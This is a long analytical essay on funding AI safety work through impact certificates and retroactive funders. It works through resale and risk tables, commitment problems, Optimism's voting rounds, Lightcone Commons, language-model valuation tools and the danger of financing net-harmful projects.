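Under the last rule, the funder pays each team for its counterfactual impact. This gives teams the right incentive to enter or stay out, though it looks harsh when two successful teams get $200,000 between them for tools worth $1.1 million. A fifth team raises the chance of getting a tool by 8.2 percentage points, worth $82,000, and adds about $12,000 in expected value from possible duplicates. Its attempt costs $100,000, so the funder and the team together would be better off without it. With only four teams, each could expect $112,000 and cover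 its costs. The other two rules still encourage the fifth team to enter.

Paying for counterfactual impact creates a different problem when one investor owns shares in several rival teams. For example, if two successful tools would earn $200,000 in total but one alone would earn $1 million, the investor would have a strong reason to suppress the second. Two teams that made a private deal would have the same incentive. A funder could avoid this by paying the first team in full, but this would encourage a race.

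An impact market can reduce duplication before anyone spends money, because the proposals are public. If four teams on Manifund are already building a tool, investors can offer a fifth team less money to build the same one or ask it to build something else. They will do so only if the funder has announced that duplicates will earn less. But then the value of each team's shares depends on whether its rivals succeed, much as a team's winnings do in a contest.

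## Resale of certificates and who bears the risk

Someone who buys shares in a project takes on several risks, and selling the shares passes those risks to the next holder. Suppose an investor has paid for the $100,000 interpretability tool from the earlier example. The team might fail to build it, or the funder might decide that the finished tool is worth nothing. The funder might also lose its money, or lose interest in interpretability, before it pays. Finally, the investor might need the money back early and find that nobody will buy the shares.

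Who bears these risks depends on how the funder pays:

| Risk | Grant | Prize | Certificate without resale | Certificate with resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work fails | Funder | Team and its backers | Investors | Whoever holds the shares when the failure comes to light |
| The work succeeds, but the funder judges it worthless | Funder | Team and its backers | Investors | Whoever holds the shares when the funder's opinion comes to light |
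| The funder changes its mind or runs out of money | Team, for any money it has not yet received | Team and its backers | Investors | Whoever holds the shares when the news breaks |
| The holder cannot sell | Does not arise | Team, which usually has no claim it can sell | Investors, who always have to wait for the funder | Any investor who wants to leave early |

Founders who keep some shares bear the same risks on those shares. Investors can lose no more than they paid for their shares, even if the project does harm.

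A prize with a clear target, such as two flights to 100 kilometres, leaves the sponsor little room to call a success worthless. The sponsor can also deposit the prize money with a third party, so that teams still get paid if the sponsor runs short of funds. A retroactive funder could deposit a fixed pot in the same way, but could not fully back an open promise to buy whatever turns out to be good.

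### Selling halfway through

Suppose the team builds the tool in two one-year stages. The prototype has a one in three chance of working. If it works, the team has a 60% chance of turning it into a tool that the funder will pay $1 million for. The overall chance of success is still 20%.

An investor, Nina, pays the team $100,000 for 62.5% of the shares, which will be worth $625,000 if the tool succeeds. Once the prototype works, the expected payout on her stake is 60% of $625,000, or $375,000. Another investor, Omar, wants an expected return of 10%, so he offers her $375,000 ÷ 1.1, or about $341,000, for the stake.

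If Nina plans to sell at this point, she has a one-in-three chance of getting 3.4 times her money and otherwise gets nothing. Her average payout is about $113,600, an expected return of 13.6%. The table shows what each of them gains or loses.

| Outcome | Chance | Nina, if she never sells | Nina, if she sells to Omar | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype fails | 66.7% | –$100,000 | –$100,000 | $0 |
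| The prototype works, but the tool fails | 13.3% | –$100,000 | +$241,000 | –$341,000 |
| The tool succeeds | 20% | +$525,000 | +$241,000 | +$284,000 |
| Average | | +$25,000 | +$13,600 | +$11,400 |

In every row, Nina and Omar together gain or lose what Nina would have gained or lost alone. Resale divides the risk by stage. Nina bears the risk that the prototype fails, and Omar bears the risk that the team can't finish the tool. They also divide the expected profit of $25,000, but resale doesn't change the tool's chance of failing.

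Selling gives Nina an expected return of 13.6% after one year, compared with 25% after two years if she keeps her shares. The 25% works out at about 11.8% a year, so selling makes sense if she can find another project as good as this one. Selling also raises her chance of getting any money back from 20% to 33%. A donor with charity dollars who only wanted to break even would pay her the full $375,000, which would raise her expected return to 25% after one year.

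The founders gain only if investors accept a lower return because they can sell. If Nina and Omar would each accept a 10% return for their year, Nina would need 60.5% of the shares instead of 62.5%. The founders would keep the other two percentage points, worth $20,000 if the tool succeeded, and the funder would still pay $1 million.

The founders could sell their shares too. If they sold all 37.5% at Omar's price once the prototype worked, they would receive about $205,000 but have no financial reason to finish the tool. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who compared impact markets with venture capital called this loss of motivation the biggest risk for an investor. Omar would probably insist that the founders keep some shares until the end.

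### What resale could achieve

The simplest benefit of resale is that people who might need their money back within a year or two can fund projects that take much longer, provided they can find a buyer for their certificates.

Resale is also supposed to free money for new projects, but it adds to their total funding only if the buyer would not otherwise have backed any. Nina could use Omar's $341,000 to pay for three more teams like this one, but Omar could have done that himself. Perhaps he would not have, because he can judge a working prototype but not a plan. If he would have, resale just changes who chooses the next projects. That may still be useful, since Nina has picked a project that is going well and grants would have given her nothing for it. But one working prototype is weak evidence of good judgment, and a market would need many such results to show who has it.

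Prices could help people who never trade. Nina's purchase valued all the shares at $160,000, and Omar's valued them at about $545,000. A foundation considering a similar project could infer from the increase that someone had examined the prototype and was willing to bet on it. With a promised payout of $1 million and a required return of 10%, Omar's price implies a 60% chance of payment. The foundation couldn't tell from the price alone how much of the remaining doubt is about the tool and how much is about the funder. Omar would pay the same if he thought the tool had an 80% chance of success and the funder had a 75% chance of paying for it if it succeeded.

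### Work whose value shows slowly

Two years is a short time in which to judge the value of research. In Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, the project's co-founder Dawn Drescher gives the example of a scientific paper. Within about three years, it is usually clear whether the paper has been published and whether other researchers are reading it. After ten years, most of its impact is clear, and after fifteen, experts hardly change their minds about it. Drescher calls this timeline idealized. A respected paper may turn out to be wrong or plagiarized, and a forgotten one may later solve an important new problem.

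A funder that pays for a paper after two years still bears some risk, because the paper may later prove worthless. A funder that waits ten years will know much more, but few investors can wait that long.

On Drescher's assumptions, an investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere can wait about 2.6 years for a retroactive funder, not the eight or nine years Drescher calculates. Drescher assumes that one in ten of the funder's own grants would succeed, compared with one in five of the investor's projects, and that vetting a project costs as much as funding it. Each success would therefore cost the funder 20 times the size of one investment, and the investor 10 times. If the funder pays what a success would have cost it, the investor makes a profit of 10 investments. Drescher then works out how long a single investment would take to grow tenfold at 30% a year. But the investor spent the equivalent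 of 10 investments to get that success and received 20, so the money only doubled, which takes about 2.6 years at that rate.

The ratio is the same for investors in the interpretability tool, since the funder expects to pay $200,000 for work that costs $100,000. The next table shows what share of the tool an investor would need if the funder took longer to pay.

| Years until the funder pays | Share needed for 10% a year | Share needed for 30% a year |
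|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 2 | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 66.6% | No deal |
| 5 | 80.5% | No deal |
| 7 | 97.4% | No deal |
| 10 | No deal | No deal |

The funder could raise the payout to make up for the delay, but at 10% a year it would have to pay at least $1.3 million after ten years, and at 30% a year almost $6.9 million.

Drescher's solution is a chain of retroactive funders, in which one buys the certificate when the paper comes out and another buys it years later, when its value is clearer. Suppose an investor who wants 30% a year sells after two years to a foundation that accepts 3% a year, which sells it eight years later. Leaving aside the risk of failure, the price has to rise 2.1-fold over the ten years for both to get their returns. If the investor had to hold the certificate the whole time, the price would have to rise almost 14-fold.

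The chain of resales works because patient, altruistic holders buy certificates from impatient ones. Drescher concludes that investors and retroactive funders are essentially the same kind of buyer, differing mainly in how much they care about profit. A funder that wants to end the chain can declare that it will never resell.

#### A buyer who isn't rich yet

The last buyer in the chain may not yet have the money when it promises to buy. Drescher imagines startups developing cultured meat, grown from animal cells. They need research on how to produce it cheaply and in large quantities, but can't afford to do it all themselves. They commit to spend much of the money they make from going public on buying certificates for this research from retroactive funders they trust. An organisation such as Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, would work out the terms with them.

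The startups would pay for the research only if they became rich, when they could easily afford it. Their promise to pay would encourage earlier funders to pay for the work now. The arrangement would also suit investors who believe in cultured meat but don't know which company will succeed, because they could back the research instead.

Drescher suggests that if one in five projects fails between the earlier funder's purchase and the startup's success, the startup might pay 120% of what that funder paid. This is slightly too low for the funder to break even. If it buys five certificates for $100,000 each and resells four for $120,000 each, it gets back only $480,000 of its $500,000. It needs 125%, or about 200% if it also wants a 10% annual return over a five-year wait.

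A much larger problem is that the startup may never get rich. If it has a one in ten chance of getting rich, the earlier funder needs 12.5 times what it paid to break even. A very successful startup might be able to afford that, but it would have to agree to the price before anyone knew which research had been useful.

AI safety has potential buyers in a similar position. Many Anthropic employees own shares that they can't sell yet, and they could promise now to later buy certificates for safety research that teams are doing today. But Drescher's plan needs a binding commitment. If the employees' promises were as easy to revoke as those of Anthropic's founders, investors would have to discount them.

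#### Early exits favour quick results

Investors who plan to sell early need projects that will produce results by then. After Scott Alexander's 2023 round for forecasting projects, a reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that this would bias their choices. If only half of all projects produce results before the funder decides, investors will choose from that half, even if the others would do more good in the long run. The reader thought this was fine for Covid research, but thought funders who want to prevent human extinction should make most of their purchases much later.

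The bias is worse when a funder has a fixed budget, because a project that is already an obvious success may take most of the money and leave little for projects that are still only promising. In the stock market, by contrast, a company that loses one backer to a rival can look for another.

One of the organisers replied that the round was a test and had to be quick. The organiser compared it to buying shares in a new startup and selling them a couple of funding rounds later, when the company has made progress but still has most of its work ahead. In an impact market that lasted long enough, someone would eventually assess the final results, and until then people could trade on what they expected those results to be.

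Chained funders would help slow projects in the same way, but only if the early buyers in the chain paid for a project's promise as well as its results. Another reader wanted funders to ignore future growth, because investors would otherwise try to guess which projects the judges would expect to grow, "optimizing for hype over substance". That rule would make the judging more concrete, but a share in a theory of alignment that might take ten years to test would be almost impossible to sell. For AI safety, paying for some promise seems worth the risk of hype.

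### Too few traders

Nina can sell only if she finds a buyer like Omar. Few people can judge an interpretability prototype, and Manifund admits only accredited investors to its certificate rounds. If Nina gets only one offer, she may have to accept it even if it is low. At $300,000, a fifth less than the expected payout, she would only break even on average, and the buyer would get all her expected profit.

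Omar also has reason to be careful. Nina has followed the team for a year and may be selling because she has noticed a problem with the prototype. He could pay an expert to test it, but the fee would reduce the $34,000 he expects to make on the deal. A price that two people agree on in these conditions is of little use to anyone else.

After the 2023 round, Manifund's staff acknowledged on Astral Codex Ten that the auctions may have priced projects badly, because there were few investors and they weren't especially interested in profit. They planned to let people who aren't accredited investors trade with charity dollars or with mana, the play money of the prediction site Manifold. This would bring in more traders, but each project would still need a few willing to study it closely.

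### Guessing what the funder wants

Even an investor who is sure that a tool will work has to guess whether the funder will value it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called the extra money investors want for taking this risk "dead weight loss", because the funder already knows what it values and so gets nothing in return.

Suppose the funder is certain it will pay for a working interpretability tool, but investors think it will pay for only two thirds of successes. To leave the founders with 37.5% of the shares, the funder has to promise $1.5 million instead of $1 million. Since the tool has a one in five chance of working, the funder expects to pay $300,000 instead of $200,000. The extra $100,000 goes to the investors and founders, so it isn't wasted, but the funder could have avoided paying it by making its intentions clear.

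Another reader suggested that funders write a short first impression of every project before investors bid. One of the organisers replied that this might work for the round's eighteen projects, but that Alexander's previous grants programme had received 500 applications. Commenting on all of them would take longer than judging them as usual, and impact markets are supposed to save funders time. The reader then proposed charging founders or investors for the first impression, so that they would ask for it only when it was worth paying for. This seems a sensible compromise, especially for expensive projects.

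The organiser's other reply was that a mature market would have many buyers. Suppose three funders each have a two in three chance of liking the finished tool, and their opinions are independent. If each funder who likes it pays a third of the $1 million, the average payment is the same as with one funder paying the full amount, but the chance of getting nothing for a working tool falls from 33% to 4%. If any funder who likes it would pay the full amount, the investor has a 96% chance of receiving the $1 million. Investors could then rely more on their own view of what is good and worry less about any one funder's taste.

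AI safety has one dominant funder, and the others mostly share its views. If one loses interest in interpretability, the others may too at the same time, and backing ten interpretability projects instead of one won't protect an investor from that.

### Repaying early backers without shares

A funder can return money to people who back good projects early without creating anything to trade. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with speculation grants, which are early payments that its speculators approve. If the main round later funds a project, the money goes back into the speculator's budget. The fund also seems to give larger budgets to speculators whose choices its evaluators like.

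Speculators also help decide which applications the evaluators consider. An applicant normally needs a speculation grant to compete on equal terms in the main round, though an evaluator can make an exception. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the 2026 round, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that it had more than 200 applications even with this filter. The fund expects evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round, or roughly nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz regularly spent more and still felt short of time.

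Lightcone Commons, the new platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, has a similar scheme but doesn't require applicants to win an early grant first. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes how a funder can give a budget to "direct grantors", who can make grants immediately without asking anyone else. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. A project that wins $50,000 in the round therefore receives another $40,000.

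Habryka encourages funders to repay grantors part of their money when a project narrowly misses out, and to give more to grantors whose projects turn out to be especially good. He hopes that eventually most successful applicants will receive some money within one or two weeks of applying. The grantor in effect insures the project against losing in the main round.

#### How the main round works

Each funder on Lightcone Commons ranks the projects it wants to support, or the evaluators whose recommendations it wants to follow. Funders that like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder giving $10 million wants a project to have $100,000, and another giving $5 million wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000, with the larger funder paying about $67,000 and the smaller one about $33,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000.

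Splitting the cost should reduce funder chicken, in which each funder waits for another to pay. A funder gains much less by holding back, though it could still pretend to care less about a popular project than it does. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system a little, but not without others noticing. He has a stake in the platform's success because he was an evaluator in its first round, and evaluators receive 2% of the grants made on their recommendation.

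Funders can leave at any time before they approve their final grants. After that, they have two months to pay, and the platform bans anyone who doesn't. This protects teams better than an informal promise, but it doesn't help a direct grantor if the main funder for a project leaves the round early.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The provisional funders included Jaan Tallinn, with $10 million on condition that others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz, with about $5 million. By mid-November 2026, the platform had settled the round's grants and published a report on them, according to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*. Because Habryka had planned only a limited number of direct grants, the round could not test the repayment rule on a large scale.

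#### What grantors risk and what they can gain

Direct grantors don't risk their own money. If a project fails to win support in the next round, the funder that supplied the budget loses the money, and the grantor has less to give away. An investor with charity dollars is in a similar position because they have already donated the money. But that investor can get back many times what they paid for a successful certificate, while a direct grantor gets back only what they gave unless a funder decides to add more.

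Suppose a grantor starts with $100,000, receives no other money, spends the whole budget before each round and is repaid 80% of it. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months, so the grantor would have about $41,000 left after a year. Grantors who wanted to keep their budgets would stick to projects the evaluators were almost certain to like.

Repayment also comes too early to reward a long shot. If a grantor gave the interpretability team its $100,000, the evaluators would decide within a few months whether to repay the grantor, long before the prototype was ready. Nina could still make a large profit if the evaluators were unimpressed but the tool later turned out to be valuable, provided some funder was willing to pay for it.

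Direct grantors can more easily find out what the evaluators want. By default they can read the same applications as the evaluators, as Lightcone Commons' *Apply* explains, and evaluators can choose to share their reasoning with them. Direct grantors also don't need to find a buyer, agree on a price or deal with securities law. Outsiders learn less from this process than they would from share prices, because funders and evaluators decide whether to make their grants and rankings public.

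Repaying grantors seems better for projects that mainly need money a few months sooner. Resale is more useful when the evidence will take years to arrive and the original funders can't wait that long.

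## Why a funder would pay for finished work, and how it sets the price

A certificate's price depends on a funder that will pay for the finished work, however many times the certificate is resold. Suppose the team has built its interpretability tool and released it for free. The funder promised $1 million, but researchers will keep using the tool even if the funder doesn't pay, and the same money could give ten new teams $100,000 each.

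This is the commitment problem, which has four steps:

1. Paying for finished work doesn't change the work.
2. The same money could bring about new work, so a funder that wants to do as much good as possible will spend it there.
3. Investors foresee this and don't buy shares.
4. Without investors the team can't start, and the funder never gets the tool.

The second step is less certain when investors hold charity dollars, because they have to spend the payment on other projects. If one in five of an investor's projects succeeds and only one in ten of the funder's, $1 million would produce two new tools if the investor spent it and one if the funder did. But the argument assumes that the investor chooses better, and it doesn't cover investors who want to keep their profits.

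Funders sometimes pay for finished work that they never promised to buy. Protocol Labs, the company where hypercerts began, describes how the Berlin organisation ProjectTogether moved resources from other projects in 2022 to help refugees from Ukraine, and funders paid for the work afterwards. ProjectTogether could afford to start without their money, but an investor deciding whether to risk $100,000 on a new team needs a stronger reason to expect that a funder will pay.

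### Making the promise hold

A funder that runs a round every year has a reputation to protect. The funder in the earlier example spends $1 million per success on its own grants but could buy a success from investors for $625,000. If it breaks its promise to pay, it saves $625,000 once, then pays an extra $375,000 for every later success because investors no longer trust it. Keeping its promise is cheaper if it expects to buy at least two more successes. If the payout were $1 million, buying from investors would save it nothing, so it would have no financial reason to protect its reputation.

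Concern for its reputation also gives a funder little reason to pay when it is about to close. Investors who know which round will be the last have reason to avoid it, and then the funder has less reason to pay in the previous round. AI safety funders don't always last long. The Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund are examples.

Depositing the $1 million with a third party solves the problem only if the funder can't get the money back by declaring every project worthless. The funder could require the third party to divide the full amount among the projects in the round. The funder would then have no reason to judge harshly, but would overpay if the projects were weak.

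A funder that sets money aside for finished work may still use it for something else. Optimism, the blockchain network that built Vitalik Buterin's scheme for paying for past work, reserved a fifth of its OP tokens for this purpose. Its *Guide to Season 9* (2026) later announced that Optimism's foundation would propose moving some or all of the roughly 775 million tokens left in the reserve to other uses.

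A binding contract works best when the result is easy to define. Kerdemelidis, who advocates flexible prizes, wants funders to set a price for a measurable outcome in a contract that neither side can change alone. He considers the lack of this protection a problem with retroactive public goods funding. A prize with published rules and a fixed purse offers similar protection, although John Harrison's dispute over the longitude prize shows that people can still disagree about how the rules apply.

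A retroactive funder usually wants to reward good work that it didn't think of in advance, which is hard to write into a contract. It could guarantee part of the payment and leave the rest to its judgment. For example, it could contract to pay $625,000 for any tool that finds hidden triggers in models the team has never seen, and offer up to $375,000 more if the tool proves especially useful. The guaranteed part alone would satisfy an investor who trusted the test and wanted a 25% return.

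### What the funder has to judge

A funder that intends to pay still has to decide how much good the work did. It can count how many researchers use an interpretability tool, but it wants to know whether the tool helped anyone find or fix a dangerous model. Some safety work may never have a visible effect. If a team develops a way to contain a model that tries to escape, and no model tries, the funder has to value the method as insurance.

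The value of research may also depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. Suppose a team finds a way to catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. The method is worth $2 million if future models still write out their reasoning, and nothing if they don't. A funder that thinks both outcomes are equally likely would pay $1 million now. If the funder waits three years to find out, it will pay either $2 million or nothing.

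Waiting doesn't change the average payment, but it makes the payment riskier for investors, and the result depends on choices by AI companies that the team can't control. However, a team that predicted those choices correctly deserves more than one that guessed wrong, and the funder can only tell them apart by judging late. The funder could buy half the certificate now for $500,000 and the other half in three years. In *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a donor describes a similar plan to wait two or three years before offering to sell the impact of their donations and volunteer work, when it would be clearer which had produced something valuable.

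#### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the interpretability tool saves researchers $50,000 worth of work a month for twenty months, or $1 million in total. If a rival would have released an equally good tool six months later, the team's counterfactual impact is only $300,000. The funder will rarely know this, because the rival may have dropped its project after hearing about the first tool.

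The funder also needs to ask whether the team would have built the tool without the promise of payment. If so, the promise had no effect, even if the tool is worth what the funder paid. An impact market can therefore be a poor use of the funder's money even when it identifies excellent work.

#### Sharing the credit

Counterfactual impact is a poor way to divide money among people who needed one another. If the team needed both computing time donated by one company and data from another to build the tool, it would not have existed if any of the three had dropped out. Paying each of them for its counterfactual impact would therefore cost the funder $3 million for a tool worth $1 million.

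One solution is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With three essential contributors, each gets a third of the value.

Suppose instead that the team needed only computing time, and that two companies each offered enough. Removing either company would make no difference, so neither has any counterfactual impact. But the three could have joined in six orders. The team completes the combination in four of them and each company in one, so the team gets about $667,000 and each company about $167,000.

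The shares always add up to the value of the tool, but someone has to decide whom to include, since the tool may also depend on earlier papers, free software and a colleague's suggestion. For most projects, a funder would do better to ask the team to agree on the shares before work starts.

### Paying what work is worth or what it cost

Refunding only the $100,000 cost of each successful tool would make investors lose money overall, because they get nothing for the failures, and would reward teams for spending more. Paying the full $1 million that a tool is worth would give teams a reason to do valuable work cheaply, but would leave the funder no better off than if nobody had built it.

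The funder can pay a price between the two, roughly what a success would have cost it through grants. This is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success the funder would have estimated beforehand. For the tool, the price is $500,000 if that estimate is 20%, and $1 million if it is 10%. Impact Markets gives the example of a charity that has succeeded ten times out of ten and plans to repeat the same $1 million project. A funder that is 99% sure of success would pay about $1.01 million, so an investor who is 99.5% sure can expect a profit of only 0.5%.

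This rule avoids paying large sums for safe projects. But the funder has to remember how likely success looked before it knew the result, and successes often seem obvious in hindsight. It could write down its estimates in advance, but then it would have to review every proposal, which is the work it hoped to leave to investors.

The funder must also decide whether to deduct what a team has already received. Optimism's principle was "impact = profit", meaning that contributors should get as much value out of the network as they put in. Under a strict version, a team that had created $1 million of value and earned $400,000 from customers would receive $600,000. It would have little reason to look for customers, since each dollar it earned would reduce its reward by a dollar. In AI safety, deducting earlier grants would also recreate funder chicken, because each funder could save money by letting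 another pay first.

### Optimism's retroactive rounds

Optimism has more experience with retroactive funding than anyone in AI safety. Its rounds rewarded software and other work that had helped its own network and Ethereum. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at over $100 million. Optimism paid in its own tokens, so the dollar value varied with the token's price.

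Selected voters, called badgeholders, decided how to divide the money. In the first round, in 2021, Optimism used quadratic voting, which counts the square root of the votes each person gives a project, so that a few very enthusiastic voters have less influence. Optimism later changed both the voters' task and how it combined their votes.

| Round | Tokens paid | What voters did | How Optimism combined the votes |
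|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (2023) | 10 million | Divided tokens among about 200 projects | Average |
| 3 (2023) | 30 million | Divided tokens among more than 600 projects | Median of the votes a project received, if at least 17 people voted for it |
| 4 (2024) | 10 million | Chose and weighted measures of impact, such as the number of users | Median, with a cap of 500,000 tokens per project |
| 5 (2024) | 8 million | Judged 20 to 30 projects in one category | Median |

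#### Too many projects, then too few measures

Round 3 had 145 voters and rewarded 501 projects. *RetroPGF 3*, a review for Optimism (Cuesta Cañada, 2024), reports that reviewers had already excluded 967 of the 1,594 applicants, mostly for spam or breaking the rules. Voters spent an average of 16 hours on the round, which would have allowed about a minute and a half for each of the 627 remaining projects.

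The 17-vote minimum made the round partly a popularity contest. Little-known projects contacted as many voters as they could, and in a small poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. Well-known projects were sure of 17 votes, so they did best to contact only their fans, since a lukewarm supporter could only lower their median.

The rewards didn't differ much, either. A project in the top 1% received only about six times as much as the median project. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 developers, received the most, but this came to about 6,000 tokens per person, while people who applied individually received an average of 15,000.

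In Round 4, voters chose among 16 measures of impact instead of judging projects one by one. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that average voting time fell to two hours and that the top fifth of applicants received about 70% of the money. In a survey, 71% of voters said the new method was more accurate than reviewing projects individually.

However, many voters didn't understand what they were choosing. Some picked measures on a logarithmic scale, where a project with 10,000 transactions might score only a third higher than one with 1,000. Most voters added a bonus for open-source projects, but an audit found problems with 20 of the 94 projects that qualified, including missing code and conflicting licences.

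In Round 5, voters went back to judging projects, in smaller groups. The rewards were more even than in any earlier round. Open Source Observer, which supplies data and analysis for the programme, calculated that the top project received 235,000 tokens and the median project 93,000. One of its staff explained that voters liked to give every useful project 1% or 2% of the money and were reluctant to give any more than 10%. A large project might therefore receive 3% to 5%, but 5% to 10% in total if it applied as five smaller ones.

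Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more. It also finds that experts and non-experts in Round 5 chose different projects, and that voters who saw both sets of results preferred the experts'. By Season 7, in 2025, citizens were voting on algorithms that scored the projects, according to Carl Cervone's *Retro Funding S7*. Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which wrote the algorithms, so he had a professional interest in this approach.

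#### How much the voting rule matters

Under most voting rules, people can gain by exaggerating. Briman and colleagues give the example of two voters who divide money between two projects. One wants a 75–25 split and the other wants everything to go to the second project. Averaging their votes gives 37.5–62.5. If the first voter pretends to want 100–0, the average becomes 50–50, which is closer to the 75–25 split that voter wants.

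The study found that none of the rules from the first four rounds prevented this. It recommends taking the median of the real ballots plus artificial ones, which are adjusted so that the total fits the budget. In simulations, this rule was harder to manipulate than the earlier ones, but the results were often only slightly better than with the medians Optimism already used.

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study partly funded by the Optimism Foundation, tentatively prefers quadratic voting. It shows that a single vote can change a median sharply. If four voters give a project 100 tokens and four give it nothing, the median is 50, but one more zero brings it down to 0. Quadratic voting is vulnerable to voters trading votes. Two voters who each give half their tokens to the other's favourite project can increase the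 support for both projects by about 41%.

Neither study can show which rule rewards the most valuable work. Briman and colleagues invented a set of ideal payments, generated the votes from it, and then measured accuracy against that same set. If real voters all overrate the same famous project, a better way of combining their votes won't correct the mistake.

#### What the money achieved

Open Source Observer acknowledged after five rounds that it had no data showing that retroactive funding led to better outcomes. In a separate analysis, it found that developer activity grew 19.8% among projects in both Rounds 2 and 3, compared with about 8% among a group of Round 3 participants. But voters had to nominate projects for Round 2, so they may have picked projects that were already doing well.

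Optimism's later reviews had the same problem. Its *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings* describes the programme's return as unclear and announces a deep cut to the programme's budget for the next season, to 5 million tokens. In the end, Optimism started no new rounds.

Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) confirms that the programme is paused after committing 81.4 million tokens, less than a tenth of the 859 million originally reserved. In August 2026 Optimism still listed the other 777.6 million as preserved for future rewards, but it expected to pay out none of them in the year to April 2027. Optimism now concentrates on selling blockchain infrastructure to companies, and its foundation thinks that letting the community distribute money no longer fits this strategy.

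Optimism kept its promises more reliably when they were specific. Before Season 7, a forum participant argued in *Season 7* that the network had been promising developers a round for almost a year and had to follow through, and that round went ahead. Optimism promised no particular round or date for the reserve, so it could stop paying without breaking a clear promise, even though developers who had spent 2025 working towards a future reward lost out.

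### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety funders would face many of the same problems with judges. A round with hundreds of projects would overwhelm the few people who can assess them, and teams would have similar reasons to lobby judges or split up their work. Small rounds in a single area, with expert judges, seem the best way to start. The judges could rank twenty tools, which is the kind of comparison they make best. The funder could study three of those tools closely enough to set a price for each, then price the rest by their place in the ranking.

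Optimism's measures of impact are harder for AI safety funders to copy. Optimism could count users, transactions and the fees they produced. AI safety funders could count citations, downloads or the number of companies using a method, but a popular method may not work, and companies may not disclose which methods they use. Independent experts are also harder to find in a small field, where a judge may have worked with the applicants or depend on the same funders.

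The rounds provide little evidence about whether investors would finance early work, because Optimism paid the projects themselves, many of which had started without any promise of a reward. Optimism also benefited directly from work that brought more users and fees to its network. An AI safety funder usually gets no such income from successful research, so it may find it even easier to abandon a promise to pay for past work.

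### Letting a language model set the price

A funder could review hundreds of finished projects cheaply if language models could value them. Manifund's staff built an early version of such a tool, Manival, in a couple of weeks in 2025. The user chooses criteria, such as the team's expertise or how convincingly the project explains its expected benefits. A search model looks for evidence online and scores the project on each criterion, then Anthropic's Claude Opus combines the results into an overall score from 0 to 10. Manifund also hoped to use Manival to estimate the total value of a project's shares, and tried simulating the judgments of particular grantmakers.

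Manifund's announcement included examples but no test of accuracy. One reader tried Manival on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. Manival had marked the project down for giving no information about the team's background, though the application contained plenty. Manifund expected Manival to be useful mainly for finding promising projects to investigate, and did not expect people to defer to its scores.

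Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a score out of ten would still be hard to test. A funder could compare the model's scores with scores from experts who hadn't seen them, though agreement might only mean that the model had learned the experts' prejudices. Predictions of specific events, such as FutureSearch's forecasts about policy groups, are easier to check, but a good record on them wouldn't show that a forecaster could put a dollar value on the work.

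Manifund's staff may also use Claude to help make the cost-effectiveness spreadsheets they plan to publish. A spreadsheet is more useful than a single score because readers can see each assumption and change the ones they doubt. For example, if Claude estimates that a tool saved 2,000 hours of research, the funder can ask the researchers whether that figure is right.

A model could also help with the commitment problem. A funder could sign a contract to pay whatever a named model estimates under published instructions, leaving itself little room to change its mind. But teams could keep running new drafts of their reports through the same model until the estimate rose. Manifund suggested that applicants use Manival to find out which parts of their proposals needed clarifying, and they could also use it to learn what raises the score. The funder could instead deposit a copy of the instructions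 with a third party, so that it couldn't rewrite them, and keep them secret until the round closed.

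## Projects that can do harm

A retroactive funder can refuse to buy the certificate of a project that did damage, but it can't make the investors pay for the damage. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 forum post by Owen Cotton-Barratt and a writer who goes by Ofer, argues that impact markets could therefore finance projects that everyone expects to make the world worse.

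### Why investors would back a bad project

A certificate is worthless whether its project achieves nothing or causes a disaster. An investor who cares only about being repaid will therefore consider how likely the good outcome is and how much a funder would pay for it, and will treat a disaster like any other failure.

Suppose a team needs $200,000 to develop and publish a new way of training AI models. There is a 50% chance that it will mainly help people make models safer, which would do $1 million worth of good, and a 50% chance that it will mainly help companies build dangerous models sooner, which would do $3 million worth of harm. Everyone agrees on these figures, and a funder will pay the full value of a good result.

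expected value = 50% × $1 million − 50% × $3 million = −$1 million

expected payout = 50% × $1 million + 50% × $0 = $500,000

No sensible funder would give this project a grant. But an investor who wants a 25% return would value all the shares at $400,000, so the team could raise its $200,000 by selling half of them. If the possible harm were $3 billion instead of $3 million, the shares would sell for the same price.

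Scott Alexander gives a similar example in *Impact Markets*. In it, a malaria project costs $1 million and does $5 million of good, but has a 25% chance of side effects that do $100 million of harm. The project's expected value is minus $20 million, but its investors can expect to receive $3.75 million on average.

### One optimist is enough

People will often disagree about whether a project is harmful. Suppose ten grantmakers consider the training method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is a good idea. The chance that at least one approves it is 65%. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, also affects ordinary grants.

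Ofer and Cotton-Barratt think a market makes the curse much worse. A certificate's price depends on the most that any future funder might pay, so nine careful funders who refuse to buy do little to lower it if a careless one might buy later, including one that doesn't exist yet. In Ofer's hypothetical example, everyone in the effective altruism community thought founding OpenAI was a mistake, but investors saw a 10% chance that some later funder would pay $1 billion for its certificates. Those investors could still have paid about $100 million for them.

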